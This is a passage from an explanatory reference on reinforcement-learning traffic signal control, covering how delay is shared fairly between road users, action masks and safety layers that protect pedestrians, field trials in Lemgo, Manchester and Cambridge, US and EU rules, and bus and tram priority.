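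The simulated traffic includes cars, lorries, motorcycles and buses but no pedestrians or cyclists, so the results don't show how long people wait at crossings. Ending a green for traffic early could harm pedestrians who cross alongside that traffic, unless the signal still leaves them enough time to finish crossing.

Side roads may serve particular neighbourhoods, but there is little evidence on how signal control shares delay between districts. The closest data come from *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026), which simulates fleets of self-driving vehicles on the road networks of three cities, including Chicago. Differences in delay between districts grew as traffic increased, and they were larger when trips were grouped by origin than by destination. The study is about coordinating vehicles, so it doesn't show whether signals would produce the same pattern.

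### Flowtack

Hendriks studied Flowtack, a controller from the Dutch engineering company Royal HaskoningDHV. About once a second, Flowtack predicts how different signal plans would affect everyone near the junction and picks the plan with the lowest weighted delay. It optimises without learning, but its weighted delay serves the same purpose as the reward in a learned controller.

Hendriks's thesis compares Flowtack with CCOL, a conventional Dutch actuated controller. CCOL has a maximum green time and works in cycles that give each direction with waiting traffic a turn, while Flowtack has neither. Hendriks concludes that moving from CCOL to Flowtack shifts control from mainly egalitarian to more utilitarian.

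This conclusion comes from the controllers' design rules, not from measured delays. The thesis also cites an earlier study, based on real traffic at three junctions in Deventer, in which Flowtack had a lower average delay and a lower maximum delay than CCOL. A more utilitarian design doesn't always increase the maximum delay.

Flowtack multiplies each second of delay by a weight that depends on how long the person has already waited. The standard weight dips soon after someone stops and rises steeply at about 100 seconds. Hendriks tried other shapes in a simulation of a Deventer junction, where the busiest flows were about 1,400 vehicles an hour and the smallest about 10:

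- A weight that rose steadily after the initial dip cut the longest delay by 23 seconds and hardly changed the average.
- A constant weight, the most utilitarian choice, raised the average delay by half a second, probably because the lights changed more often.
- A weight that fell as people waited raised the longest delay to 586 seconds.

The best results came from combining the rising weight with a multiplier for each direction:

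multiplier = √(C / S)

C is the number of road users who can't go at the same time as those travelling in that direction, and S is the number who can, including that direction's own users. A side road that conflicts with a busy main road therefore gets a high multiplier. The combination cut the longest delay by more than half a minute and raised the average delay, about 12.5 seconds, by roughly 1 second.

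The gain depends on how uneven the traffic is. At a simulated junction in Rotterdam, similar settings lowered the Gini coefficient by about 4% when all directions were equally busy. When most traffic was on the main road, they lowered it by about 15% and cut the longest delay by 26 seconds, but raised the average delay by 2.5 seconds.

Unlike most fairness studies, the thesis also compares delay across modes. In Deventer, Flowtack gave pedestrians a weight of 4 and cyclists a weight of 2 to compensate for detectors that undercount them. Pedestrians made up 2.9% of road users but still had 4.2% of the delay. Cyclists made up 13.5% of road users and had 5.3% of the delay.

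Hendriks then raised the pedestrian weight to 5.8 and lowered the cyclist weight to 0.8. The pedestrians' share of the delay fell only to 3.8%, and the cyclists' share rose only to 6.3%. The junction's layout partly explains these results, because most cyclists used a path that crossed only a side road, and mode weights can't fully offset that kind of advantage.

### Objections to fairness rules

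Aiming only for equal delays can make people worse off. If all ten travellers in the earlier example waited 100 seconds, the Gini coefficient would be 0, but nine of them would wait longer than under plan A and none would wait less. Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn that nearly equal waits can reduce the number of vehicles a junction handles, and Hendriks notes that congestion can make delays more equal by delaying everyone. The generalised Gini objective avoids this problem because it never prefers a plan that lengthens some waits and shortens none. A designer who uses the ordinary Gini coefficient should also report the average delay.

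A more serious objection is that the rules conflict, so a designer can justify almost any controller by choosing a suitable measure. The conflict is sometimes small in practice, as with the waiting-time change in Esslingen. Where it is large, a designer who leaves out fairness is still choosing a rule, because minimising total delay is one of them. A designer can combine rules by setting a limit on waits and then minimising total delay among the plans that meet it. In the ten-traveller example, a limit of 90 seconds rules out plan A. Publishing the results under several measures also makes it harder to hide poor results for one group.

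Even if the rules can be combined, a traffic engineer or reward designer may lack the authority to decide whose time matters more. Hendriks leaves that decision to traffic engineers and policy makers. The decision can't rest on delay figures alone because, as Riehl and colleagues acknowledge, people's sense of fairness may also depend on who is travelling, how and why. For example, a council might accept longer waits for drivers near a school.

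Elected officials can decide that no pedestrian should wait more than 90 seconds, but they are unlikely to debate whether η should be 0.25. Engineers can tell them beforehand how much delay the 90-second limit would add for everyone else, and residents can use a watch to check whether a signal meets it.

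## Fixed limits around a learned controller

A 90-second limit on waiting protects pedestrians only if the controller cannot exceed it. A penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee that, because a large enough benefit for one group can outweigh any fixed penalty for harming another. Engineers therefore keep some protections out of the reward and write them as rules that the trained policy cannot override.

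### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a controller loses 1 point of reward for each vehicle-second of delay and 500 points for ending the pedestrian clearance time 4 seconds early. If ending it early lets 40 vehicles reach the next signal on green and saves each 15 seconds, the controller gains 600 points and loses 500, so it cuts the crossing short. A penalty of 5,000 points only raises the number of vehicles needed to outweigh it. Very large penalties can also make training unstable, which is why the researchers in Charlotte capped theirs.

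Even a well-chosen penalty leaves occasional errors. A controller that decides every 5 seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. If one decision in 10,000 cuts a crossing short, this happens about 12 times a week. An engineer can also check a written rule before the signal goes into service, but cannot determine a minimum crossing time by inspecting a neural network's weights.

Protections such as enough time to finish crossing and a maximum wait should hold even when breaking them would save other people time, so fixed limits suit them. Within those limits, the reward can still determine how the controller shares delay.

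Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers rarely discussed safety and interpretability. The few safeguards they list vary in strength. One system enforced a minimum green for pedestrians and blocked the controller's actions while it detected them on the crossing. Another passed the policy's output through logical rules taken from signal controllers. A third discouraged long red lights during training, but the trained policy could still produce them.

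### From the policy to the lamps

Action masking removes forbidden phases before the policy chooses, so the policy cannot pick one however much reward it would bring. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 50% to holding the current green, 30% to switching streets and 20% to the pedestrian phase. If the current green has reached its maximum length, the mask sets the first probability to zero, and the others rise to 60% and 40%.

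A safety layer checks each request the policy makes. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, describe one that traffic engineers wrote in professional signal-planning software. If the policy tries to end a phase before pedestrians have had their minimum green, the layer ignores the request and keeps the current phase. Each refusal extends the green for those who have it and makes everyone else wait longer.

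The signal controller in the roadside cabinet then turns the accepted request into lamp colours. It times the yellow, all-red and pedestrian intervals using values an engineer has entered. A separate unit, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage in the lamp circuits. In the United States, it switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects a dangerous fault.

| Stage | What it catches | What it can miss |
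|---|---|---|
| Action masking | Phases that its rules forbid at that moment | Errors in the rules or in its record of the current phase |
| Safety layer | Unlawful requests, including those that a faulty mask lets through | Lawful requests that keep a crossing waiting |
| Signal controller | Requests that would shorten its programmed intervals | Wrongly entered timings and phases that the policy never requests |
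| Conflict monitor | Conflicting greens, failed red lamps and very short yellows | A pedestrian who never gets a green |

A pedestrian signal that stays red all day never conflicts with another signal, so the monitor detects no fault. The other stages don't prevent this either unless an engineer sets a maximum wait for them to enforce. In the Manchester simulation, the equipment enforced minimum greens and clearance times, but pedestrians still waited about 850 seconds under one of the rewards.

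These checks also allow turning conflicts. *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023) describes phases of "non- or partially conflicting traffic flows". In a partial conflict, drivers turn across a crossing that has a green signal and must give way. Engineers mark such combinations as permitted, so removing the risk requires a different phase design, such as an exclusive pedestrian phase.

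Designers disagree about whether a controller needs both masking and a safety layer. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a mask makes the layer unnecessary. In their proposed design for street use, the chosen phase goes straight to the unit that sets the lamp colours. But a mask relies on a correct record of the current phase and how long it has run. If a software fault corrupts that record, the mask can allow an unsafe change, while a safety layer with its own clock would still block it.

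### One decision, step by step

The following procedure combines a mask with a maximum wait. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no study:

1. List every phase, including the current one.
2. If the current phase has not reached its minimum green, or if people on the crossing still need clearance time, keep only the current phase.
3. For each phase still on the list, work out how soon everyone now at a red light could get a green if the controller chose that phase.
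4. Add the time they have already waited. If anyone's total exceeds the maximum wait, remove the phase.
5. Let the policy choose from the phases that remain.
6. If the phase changes, run the yellow and the all-red before the new green.

At the example junction, the controller makes a decision every 5 seconds. The minimum green for vehicles is 10 seconds, and yellow and all-red take 5 seconds in total. The exclusive pedestrian phase lasts 19 seconds, including its clearance time, and the maximum wait is 90 seconds. The north–south street has had its minimum green, and a pedestrian has waited 78 seconds.

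| Choice | Soonest pedestrian green | Total pedestrian wait | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold north–south for 5 seconds | in 10 s | 88 s | keeps it |
| Switch to east–west | in 20 s | 98 s | removes it |
| Start the pedestrian phase | in 5 s | 83 s | keeps it |

If the policy holds the green, the pedestrian will have waited 83 seconds by the next decision. Holding again would bring the wait to 93 seconds, so the mask allows only the pedestrian phase, which starts when the wait reaches 88 seconds. Even a policy trained with a reward based only on vehicles has to serve the crossing.

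The limit adds little delay for drivers at a quiet crossing. If one pedestrian arrives per minute and the controller always delays the phase as long as the limit allows, the phase runs about every 157 seconds: 7 seconds of walk interval, an average of 60 seconds until the next person arrives, and 90 seconds of waiting. At the earlier estimate of 201 vehicle-seconds of delay per phase, this adds about 2.2 seconds to the average vehicle's delay. The 157-second interval is also close to the 155 seconds that gave the lowest total delay for everyone.

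At ten pedestrians a minute, the same limit allows an interval of about 103 seconds, about twice the best value of 49 seconds. A maximum wait prevents the worst neglect in this case, but it does not replace a reward that includes pedestrians.

### When two limits collide

Now suppose a driver on the east–west street has waited 80 seconds and the pedestrian 78. If the pedestrian goes first, the driver's green starts 24 seconds later, after a wait of 104 seconds. If the driver goes first, the pedestrian's green starts 20 seconds later, after a wait of 98 seconds. Both choices break the limit, and holding the north–south green would make both people wait even longer. The mask removes every phase, so the controller needs a rule for what to do next.

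The controller should not shorten minimum greens or clearance times, because doing so could put someone in the path of traffic. It has to exceed the maximum wait instead. It could choose the smallest overrun, which here means serving the driver first and exceeding the limit by 8 seconds. Alternatively, a city could decide in advance that pedestrians go first. In either case, the controller should record the breach so that engineers can see at which crossings waits regularly exceed the limit.

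A mask that tested the possible orders of service would have prevented this conflict between deadlines. The simple procedure checks each person's deadline separately, even though the two people cannot go at the same time. Ten seconds earlier, when the waits were 70 and 68 seconds, the controller could still have served the driver at 75 seconds and the pedestrian at 88. The better mask would have removed the option to hold the green at that point. With three phases, there are only a few orders to test.

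A mask cannot enforce a maximum wait that is shorter than the junction's signal timings allow. When both streets have traffic waiting, a pedestrian who arrives just after the walk interval must wait for the remaining 12 seconds of the pedestrian phase, then for two vehicle greens of at least 10 seconds, each followed by a 5-second change. The total is at least 42 seconds, so a 30-second limit cannot be met.

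A limit on waiting time starts counting only when a button or sensor registers someone, so it does not protect people the detectors miss unless the crossing gets a turn automatically. On a wide road with a central island, a separate 90-second limit for each half still allows a total wait of three minutes.

### Giving the policy fewer choices

A designer can also limit neglect by giving the policy less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the phases always run in the same order, and the policy sets only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. If such a signal had three phases and 5-second changes between them, the longest wait for a phase would be 60 + 60 + 15 = 135 seconds. This limit holds without timing each pedestrian's wait, but it covers a crossing only if the crossing's phase runs in every cycle.

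*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) builds its controller on the eight-phase structure of ordinary US signal controllers. That structure arranges the phases in two sequences, called rings, and pairs only movements that can run together. In simulation, the controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with optimised actuated control. The paper lists several problems to solve before field use, including simplified signal timings in much of the earlier research and too few tests under changing traffic.

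The German city of Ingolstadt took a more cautious approach. KIVI Projektkonsortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)*, the final report on a project that ran from 2020 to 2024, describes a learned controller that adjusts only certain time parameters in the existing signal program. That program still runs the signals, which keeps them safe and coordinated. The controller's designers could therefore use equipment that cities already have, but it has less room to improve on the engineers' plan. The designers trained the controller in simulation, and the report gives no street results for it.

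### LemgoRL and the effect of masking

The best-documented attempt to move a learned controller from simulation to the street began in Lemgo, Germany. In 2021, Müller and colleagues released LemgoRL, an open simulation of a congested junction, OWL322. They counted cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians there for 70 minutes during an afternoon rush hour. The controller chose a phase every second, as German signal equipment commonly does, and the safety layer checked each choice.

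The reward penalised queue length, the wait of the first vehicle in each lane and the wait of the first pedestrian at each crossing. The table shows average waits in seconds.

| Control method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 37.9 | 2.0 |
| Longest queue first | 63.1 | 8.2 |
| Fixed timings | 96.1 | 16.2 |

Müller and colleagues suggest that pedestrians gained so much because only the learned controller was rewarded for reducing their waits. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of the reward. The pedestrian figure also seems to include moments when nobody was waiting, so it is probably lower than the average wait per person.

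In 2022, Müller and Sabatelli used the same junction to compare masking with a safety layer. They represented the phases as points in a graph and the lawful changes as arrows between them. An arrow is open only when the timing rules allow the change. For each phase i, the mask is

m_i = 1 if the controller may enter or stay in phase i now, and 0 otherwise

For example, the phase in which pedestrians cross alongside the main-road traffic had to last at least 10 seconds before the pedestrian green could end. A change from one street to the other had to go through an all-red phase. A second mask removed phases that would irritate drivers, such as a green for the same street that had green before the all-red. The controller could pick only phases that both masks allowed.

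The researchers trained each version five times. The table gives the longest red-light wait per lane or crossing, averaged over all lanes or crossings and over the best three runs.

| Version | Vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer, no masking | 62.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Masking for safety | 53.3 s | 18.7 s |
| Masking for safety and driver comfort | 58.4 s | 14.8 s |

Masking made training more reliable. Without it, two of the five runs settled on poor policies, and the other three usually learned more slowly. But the masked controller lengthened pedestrian waits by about a third. Müller and Sabatelli explain that it had learned to favour vehicles because this increased the reward, which counted a second of vehicle waiting four times as much as a second of pedestrian waiting.

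With the comfort rules, which were meant to reduce driver stress, the pedestrian wait fell back to 14.8 seconds. However, pedestrian waits under safety masking varied from 14.8 to 21.5 seconds between training runs, so five runs are too few to show that the rules caused the improvement. None of the versions limited how long a pedestrian could wait.

### KI4LSA on the street

KI4LSA, the project behind both studies, then used a learned controller to run the real junction. The system combined cameras and radar with a computer in the signal cabinet, and fixed safety rules applied to every decision. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) reports that vehicles' travel time fell by about 10% on average. The project had planned to control ten signals, but equipping the junctions took so much work that it controlled only one.

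*KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (Müller, 2024) reports nine comparisons between the learned controller and the conventional one, each lasting one to several hours. The team chose periods with very similar traffic, either medium or heavy, and measured travel times within view of the cameras. Because cameras miss vehicles that queue further back, the team also checked Google travel data for 300 metres in each direction, which showed a reduction too.

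This is evidence that a learned controller can work on a street, but the 10% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from nine selected comparisons at one junction. The street results also cover only vehicles. The reward included pedestrians' travel time, but the camera software recognised only cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers, a class that combined bicycles with motorcycles. The team did not report how long pedestrians waited on the street. The reported cuts of 15% to 20% in noise and pollutants, and of up to 20% in stops, come from simulation.

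The follow-up, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, ran from June 2024 to December 2025. It aimed to train a controller for several connected junctions on a busy street in Bremerhaven, using real traffic data and a separate safety controller. The project planned to test this only in simulation, and its description gives no results. *Towards adaptive traffic pattern clustering reinforcement learning in traffic signal control* (Klein and Redeker, May 2026), from the same institute, proposes training a separate controller for each traffic pattern but leaves testing and deployment to later work.

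### Manchester and Cambridge

Vivacity Labs, a British company, used reinforcement learning at a real signal before KI4LSA, which Fraunhofer calls the first such use. Dron (2021) reports in *Vivacity demos AI junction control* that the company installed its first controller on the border of Manchester and Salford in January 2020 and added two more junctions that year. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and Knutins (2020) compared vehicle-based rewards in simulation in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, and also report that their work was later used to manage real traffic.

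By 2021, a single learned controller was running five junctions, according to *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an article by Vivacity in Highways News. At one junction, the company compared its controller with the existing system from 7am to 7pm, without staff constantly watching. Early results showed journey times 30% shorter on key routes. *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, another article by the company, in Future Transport News, puts the average reduction at 23%. Vivacity also reported a 45% cut in vehicle waiting in a simulation of six junctions.

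The company produced these street figures itself, and Dron notes that the pandemic made comparisons with normal traffic difficult. They also include little information about pedestrians. The sensors could recognise nine types of road user, but the company used vehicle delay as its main measure. It planned to add stopped time for pedestrians and cyclists, and to seek an independent evaluation.

A later trial in Cambridge was better placed to fill this gap. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) lists average waits for pedestrians and cyclists, and bus journey times, among the planned measurements. Connecting Cambridgeshire later reported that the learned controller performed as well for motor traffic as MOVA, a British system that adjusts signals at single junctions without learning. It also reported "significant benefits for active travel" but gave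 no waiting times.

The company, now called VivaCity, says an outside evaluation found its sensors as accurate as induction loops by day and night. Its summary doesn't include waiting times for pedestrians or cyclists either. The trial led to a new option that lets a city keep the phases in a fixed order, which would make the signal more predictable for people waiting to cross.

### What US rules require

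According to FHWA, states had two years from January 18, 2024, to adopt the 11th edition of the US manual, so the deadline passed in January 2026. The current version, Revision 1 of March 2026, requires the full clearance time and a steady hand signal before conflicting traffic gets a green. It recommends the usual walk interval and walking speed but does not require them.

A designer should still treat all of these as fixed limits, because an engineer needs a good reason to depart from a recommendation, and a higher reward for the policy is not a good reason. The manual sets no maximum wait, so a signal could comply with the pedestrian timings and still keep someone waiting at the kerb for a quarter of an hour.

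Disability law adds requirements for how signals convey information. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to make their services accessible. In 2020, a federal court found that New York City had broken the law because the great majority of its pedestrian signals gave blind people no usable information. It later ordered the city to install accessible signals, which indicate the walk interval by sound and vibration, at more than 9,000 junctions within ten years.

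The US Access Board's 2023 guidelines for streets require such signals at new and altered crossings that have pedestrian signals. They also require the clearance time to assume a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second or slower, which the manual only recommends. The guidelines become enforceable when a federal department adopts them. The Department of Transportation adopted them for transit stops in 2024, but the Department of Justice is responsible for rules on city streets in general.

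With a learned controller, a crossing's sound and vibration must follow the walk signal shown by the lamps, not the phase the policy has requested. Otherwise, the safety layer could refuse a request after the sound has started, and a blind pedestrian could step into moving traffic. If the controller keeps changing the order of phases, blind pedestrians also have a less reliable guide in the sound of traffic to when the next crossing will come.

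### Maximum waits in national rules

Chen and colleagues mention regulations in Germany, the UK and China that address pedestrian delay, without quoting a limit. Germany's highway capacity manual, the HBS, comes close to a maximum-wait rule. It grades a crossing by its longest pedestrian wait and gives the worst grade above 85 seconds. But engineers use these grades to judge a design, and the grades do not prevent a controller from making pedestrians wait longer once it is running. A city that wants a firm limit has to include it in the specification when it buys the controller.

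### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act lists AI intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of road traffic as high-risk. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for listed systems start on 2 December 2027. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, event logs, human oversight and tests of accuracy and robustness.

A learned signal controller is not automatically high-risk. In its 2024 text, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The classification therefore depends on what the system does and what happens when it fails:

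- If the policy only requests phases and separate fixed logic refuses anything unsafe, a failure mainly causes delay. The supplier can argue that the policy is not a safety component.
- If the learned system's own mask is the only protection against an unsafe change, as in Müller and Sabatelli's proposed design, the system performs a safety function and is probably high-risk.
- If AI detects slow walkers and extends their crossing time, a failure could leave someone in the road, so the case for high-risk status is also strong.

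The first argument is weaker because long waits lead some people to cross on red. A policy that makes pedestrians wait too long could therefore endanger them without ever making an unlawful request. A supplier's case for relying on the safety layer would be stronger if that layer also enforced a maximum wait.

The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A controller that decides who gets a green light would be unlikely to qualify, and a supplier who claims the exemption has to document the reasons.

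High-risk status would not by itself protect pedestrians from unequal treatment. The Act sets no maximum wait. It requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, but it exempts systems in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic. A city could therefore meet its duties under the Act without comparing how long drivers, pedestrians and disabled people wait at its signals.

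## Priority for buses and trams

Many cities give buses and trams priority at signals, which shortens their trips by taking green time from other road users. A reward calculated per vehicle gives a learned controller little incentive to provide this priority. Designers can add it in several ways, and their choice affects who waits longer.

### How a signal helps a bus

In the simplest kind of priority, engineers choose fixed signal timings that suit the bus routes, which requires no detectors. In *Collaborative Control Method of Transit Signal Priority Based on Cooperative Game*, Qin and Zhang (2024) call this passive priority and trace it back to 1973. The method works best where buses are frequent.

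Active priority responds to individual buses. A bus reports its position by radio, or a detector picks it up, and the controller estimates when it will reach the stop line. The controller can then do one of three things:

- **Green extension:** hold the bus's green a few seconds longer so that it gets through.
- **Early green:** end the other phases sooner so that the bus's green starts early.
- **Phase insertion:** add an extra phase for the bus or tram outside the usual order.

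A second message or detector ends the request once the bus has crossed. The controller then returns to its normal timings, and may give the other street extra time in the next cycle or two to make up for the green time it lost.

Extending a green usually disrupts other traffic less than starting one early. Suppose the bus's street has 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, and priority can add up to 10 seconds. If buses arrive evenly over the cycle, an extension helps one bus in nine and saves it about 45 seconds. An early green helps five in nine and saves each about 9 seconds. Averaged over all buses, both save 5 seconds per bus, but the early green takes time from the other street five times as often.

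Cities can also restrict priority to buses that are late or full.

### What one bus gains and others lose

Suppose a longer green saves 15 seconds for a bus carrying 40 people. It also causes a 15-second delay for 12 cars on the other street, with an average of 1.5 people each, and for six pedestrians waiting to cross the bus's street.

| Group | Vehicle-seconds | Person-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | +15 | +600 |
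| 12 cars | −180 | −270 |
| Six pedestrians | 0 | −90 |
| Total | −165 | +240 |

Counting people instead of vehicles in the reward changes the preferred action from making the bus wait to letting it through. With these numbers, the bus needs more than 24 people on board to justify delaying the cross traffic (360 ÷ 15), which is a reason to give priority only to fuller buses. The calculation leaves out cars on the bus's own street, which also benefit from the longer green.

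The result changes if the signal skips an exclusive pedestrian phase to give the bus priority. If the six pedestrians wait another 90 seconds, they lose 540 person-seconds. People in cars lose another 270, so the total loss is 810 person-seconds, which is more than the bus passengers gain.

### What priority may not do to pedestrians

A mandatory rule in Section 4F.20 of the US federal manual forbids shortening or omitting the pedestrian change interval during priority. In the text that Wisconsin DOT publishes, the rule also applies while the signal moves into and out of priority, so a controller can't make up lost time afterwards by giving people less time to finish crossing.

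The walk interval has weaker protection. Priority can cut a 20-second walk interval to the usual 7 seconds, but not below the time the manual describes. It can't omit the walk signal while parallel traffic has a green, but it can skip the whole phase for both vehicles and pedestrians. Section 4F.20 doesn't limit how many times in a row priority may skip a phase, including an exclusive pedestrian phase.

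The NCUTCD, a committee that proposes changes to the manual, explained in 2013 that the change interval is required only after a walk signal. If nobody has called for a walk signal and the controller hasn't shown one, priority can end the phase sooner.

These limits are current, and in January 2026 California switched to a manual that substantially conforms to the federal one, according to Caltrans' *CA Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices 2026* (2026).

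The rules also affect how early a signal needs to detect a bus. At 40 mph, a bus detected 800 feet away reaches the stop line in about 14 seconds. If a 19-second exclusive pedestrian phase has just begun, the bus has to wait about 5 seconds. With earlier detection, the controller could finish the pedestrian phase before the bus arrived.

### A separate policy for buses

Buses arrive too rarely for a controller to learn about them easily. If one comes every 15 minutes and covers the last 800 feet to the signal in 14 seconds, a bus is approaching during less than 2% of the controller's training. Many researchers therefore add buses to the simulation, in one case up to 60 an hour. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter, 2024) warns that a controller trained this way may delay other traffic unnecessarily when buses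 are infrequent.

A learned controller developed at Georgia Tech uses two policies. One controls the signals until a bus comes within 800 feet, and the other takes over until the bus has crossed the junction. The bus policy's reward is the negative of the bus's delay, with large penalties for long side-street queues and for ending a green while many vehicles are still waiting. The reward doesn't otherwise count other people's delay, so the designers have to set the penalties and queue limits carefully.

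In a simulation with traffic at 95% of capacity, the bus policy cut bus travel time by about 21% compared with the general policy alone. Side-street delay rose slightly in the five minutes after each bus. Kwesiga and colleagues also tested an actuated signal with conventional priority, which could extend a green by up to 20 seconds and skip phases. Buses were only slightly faster under the learned policy than under this signal, so most of the benefit came from giving buses priority rather than from learning how to give it. The actuated signal also seemed to delay side-street left turns less.

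The follow-up, *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, covers two junctions 1,600 feet apart with a bus stop between them. When each junction had its own independently trained bus policy, bus travel time fell by 22%. The largest increase in delay was about 18%, for one side-street left turn. Training the two policies together cut bus travel time by 27%, and most side-street delays rose only slightly.

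Part of the improvement may come from earlier warning, because the second junction could start preparing when the bus reached the first. But the jointly trained policies also had a different reward, which included delay to general traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how much coordination alone contributed.

### Bus delay inside the general reward

A single policy can handle all traffic if its reward gives buses extra weight. Person-weighted rewards such as *HumanLight* do this by counting passengers. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, instead use a weight w that operators can change at any time without retraining the policy:

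R = −w × (bus delay) − (1 − w) × (delay of all vehicles + penalty)

The penalty applies when the average delay of the most delayed 10% of other vehicles exceeds 120 seconds. Buses appear in both terms, so apart from the penalty, a second of bus delay counts 1/(1 − w) times as much as a second of car delay. At w = 0.7, a bus counts as 3.3 cars. For each of the 40 people on a bus to count as much as a person in a car, w would have to be about 0.96.

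The researchers simulated 13 junctions based on real ones in US cities and trained a policy for each. The table shows average delays in seconds at two of the junctions. The rule-based controller adds green extension and early green to the fixed-time plan.

| Junction and controller | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-off 10% of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, fixed-time | 23.2 | 23.2 | 68.9 |
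| New York, rule-based priority | 17.0 | 23.7 | 70.4 |
| New York, learned, w = 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 57.9 |
| New York, learned, w = 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 61.5 |
| Chicago, fixed-time | 93.7 | 92.0 | 295.0 |
| Chicago, rule-based priority | 58.9 | 83.3 | 253.3 |
| Chicago, learned, w = 0.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 165.0 |
| Chicago, learned, w = 0.7 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 198.0 |

In New York, raising the weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 saved each bus about 5 seconds and delayed other vehicles by about 2 seconds. In Chicago, the same change saved buses less than 4 seconds, which is within the variation between runs, while the delay of the worst-off 10% rose by 33 seconds. Adam and Schmidtner recommend moderate weights for ordinary use and high weights only for exceptional situations. A weight that counted every bus passenger equally would fall in the range they advise against for ordinary use.

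At 11 of the 13 junctions, the learned policy served both buses and other vehicles better than rule-based priority did at most of the weights tested. At one of the other two, in Chicago, it never did, even though the researchers had used that junction to tune the training. The policy tended to do worse at junctions with more phases.

These gains look much larger than those at Georgia Tech, probably because the baseline was weaker. The rule-based controller worked on top of a fixed-time plan, whereas the Georgia Tech policy was compared with an actuated signal that already responded to traffic.

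### A conventional module that overrides the policy

A city could also keep its existing priority module and let it override the learned policy whenever a bus requests a green. Engineers know these modules and can check their rules. However, an override can leave queues that were rare in training, and the policy may recover from them badly. Training it with the module switched on would reduce this risk. Neither Georgia Tech nor Adam and Schmidtner tested this combination.

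The closest test used max-pressure control, which doesn't learn. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2022 design by Xu and colleagues for buses with their own lanes. It runs max-pressure control until it detects a bus, then gives the bus a green if no other bus needs a conflicting one. In simulation, both buses and private vehicles had shorter average travel times than under the fixed-time and adaptive controllers with priority that the researchers tested. Max-pressure control calculates each decision from the current queues, so an override can't put it in a situation it wasn't trained for, as could happen with a learned controller.

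### Passenger numbers in max-pressure control

Max-pressure control can give buses and trams priority without being overridden. *OCC-MP* (2024) multiplies the pressure of each movement by the average number of people per vehicle. If ten cars with 1.5 people each and a bus with 40 are waiting to enter an empty road, the average is five people per vehicle, so the pressure rises from 11 to 55. A badly congested cross street can still have higher pressure than the bus's movement, which limits the harm to other traffic.

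With this method, the signal may hold a green that a bus can't use because it has stopped for passengers just before the junction. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Transit-MP*, therefore leave a bus or tram out of the pressure calculation until it has passed its last stop before the junction. They tested this in a simulation of three junctions in Amsterdam with eight bus lines and seven tram lines.

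Adding only this rule to OCC-MP cut delay by 31.6% for bus and tram passengers and by 16.9% for private cars. Because the rest of the controller stayed the same, this is good evidence that the wasted green delayed cars as well as buses and trams, although each simulation was run only three times. The full controller also replaces the vehicle count with the time each vehicle has spent on the road, which cut passengers' delay by a further 17.9% and private cars' delay by 21.8%. Cities can also avoid the problem by moving the stop to the far side of the junction, where both Georgia Tech simulations place it.

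Transit-MP depends on vehicles that report their position by radio. Tan and colleagues assume that all buses and trams do this but only some cars do. If one car in ten reports, 12 cars carrying 18 people count on average as 1.8 people, so buses get more priority than their passenger numbers justify. As more cars reported, passengers' delay rose under most of the controllers.

Cars that don't report can also fill a road without ever getting a green light. To address this, Tan and colleagues estimated the unreported queues from past traffic. With one car in ten reporting, the estimates cut average vehicle delay from 337 seconds to 281 and passengers' delay from 33 seconds to about 30.

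Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PriEco-DRL*, compared a similar max-pressure controller with conventional signals on an Amsterdam corridor with eight bus lines. They also trained a policy to adjust the speed of electric buses to fit the signals. The table shows delays in seconds and the total number of stops buses made away from bus stops.

| Control | Car delay | Bus delay | Unscheduled bus stops |
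|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 1,616 | 582 | 306 |
| Actuated, no priority | 414 | 318 | 136 |
| Max-pressure with priority | 321 | 281 | 69 |
| The same, with learned bus driving | 309 | 220 | 48 |

The fixed-time result is weak evidence about priority because the simulated corridor was gridlocked. Max-pressure control with priority cut bus delay by 12% and car delay by 22% compared with the actuated signal. Since cars gained more than buses, much of the improvement probably came from better control of traffic in general.

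The learned driving policy helped buses without taking more green time from anyone. The version in the table used about 10% more energy than ordinary driving. A faster version cut bus delay to 190 seconds but used 25% more energy. An economical version cut it to 238 seconds while using 6% less energy.

### When two buses need different greens

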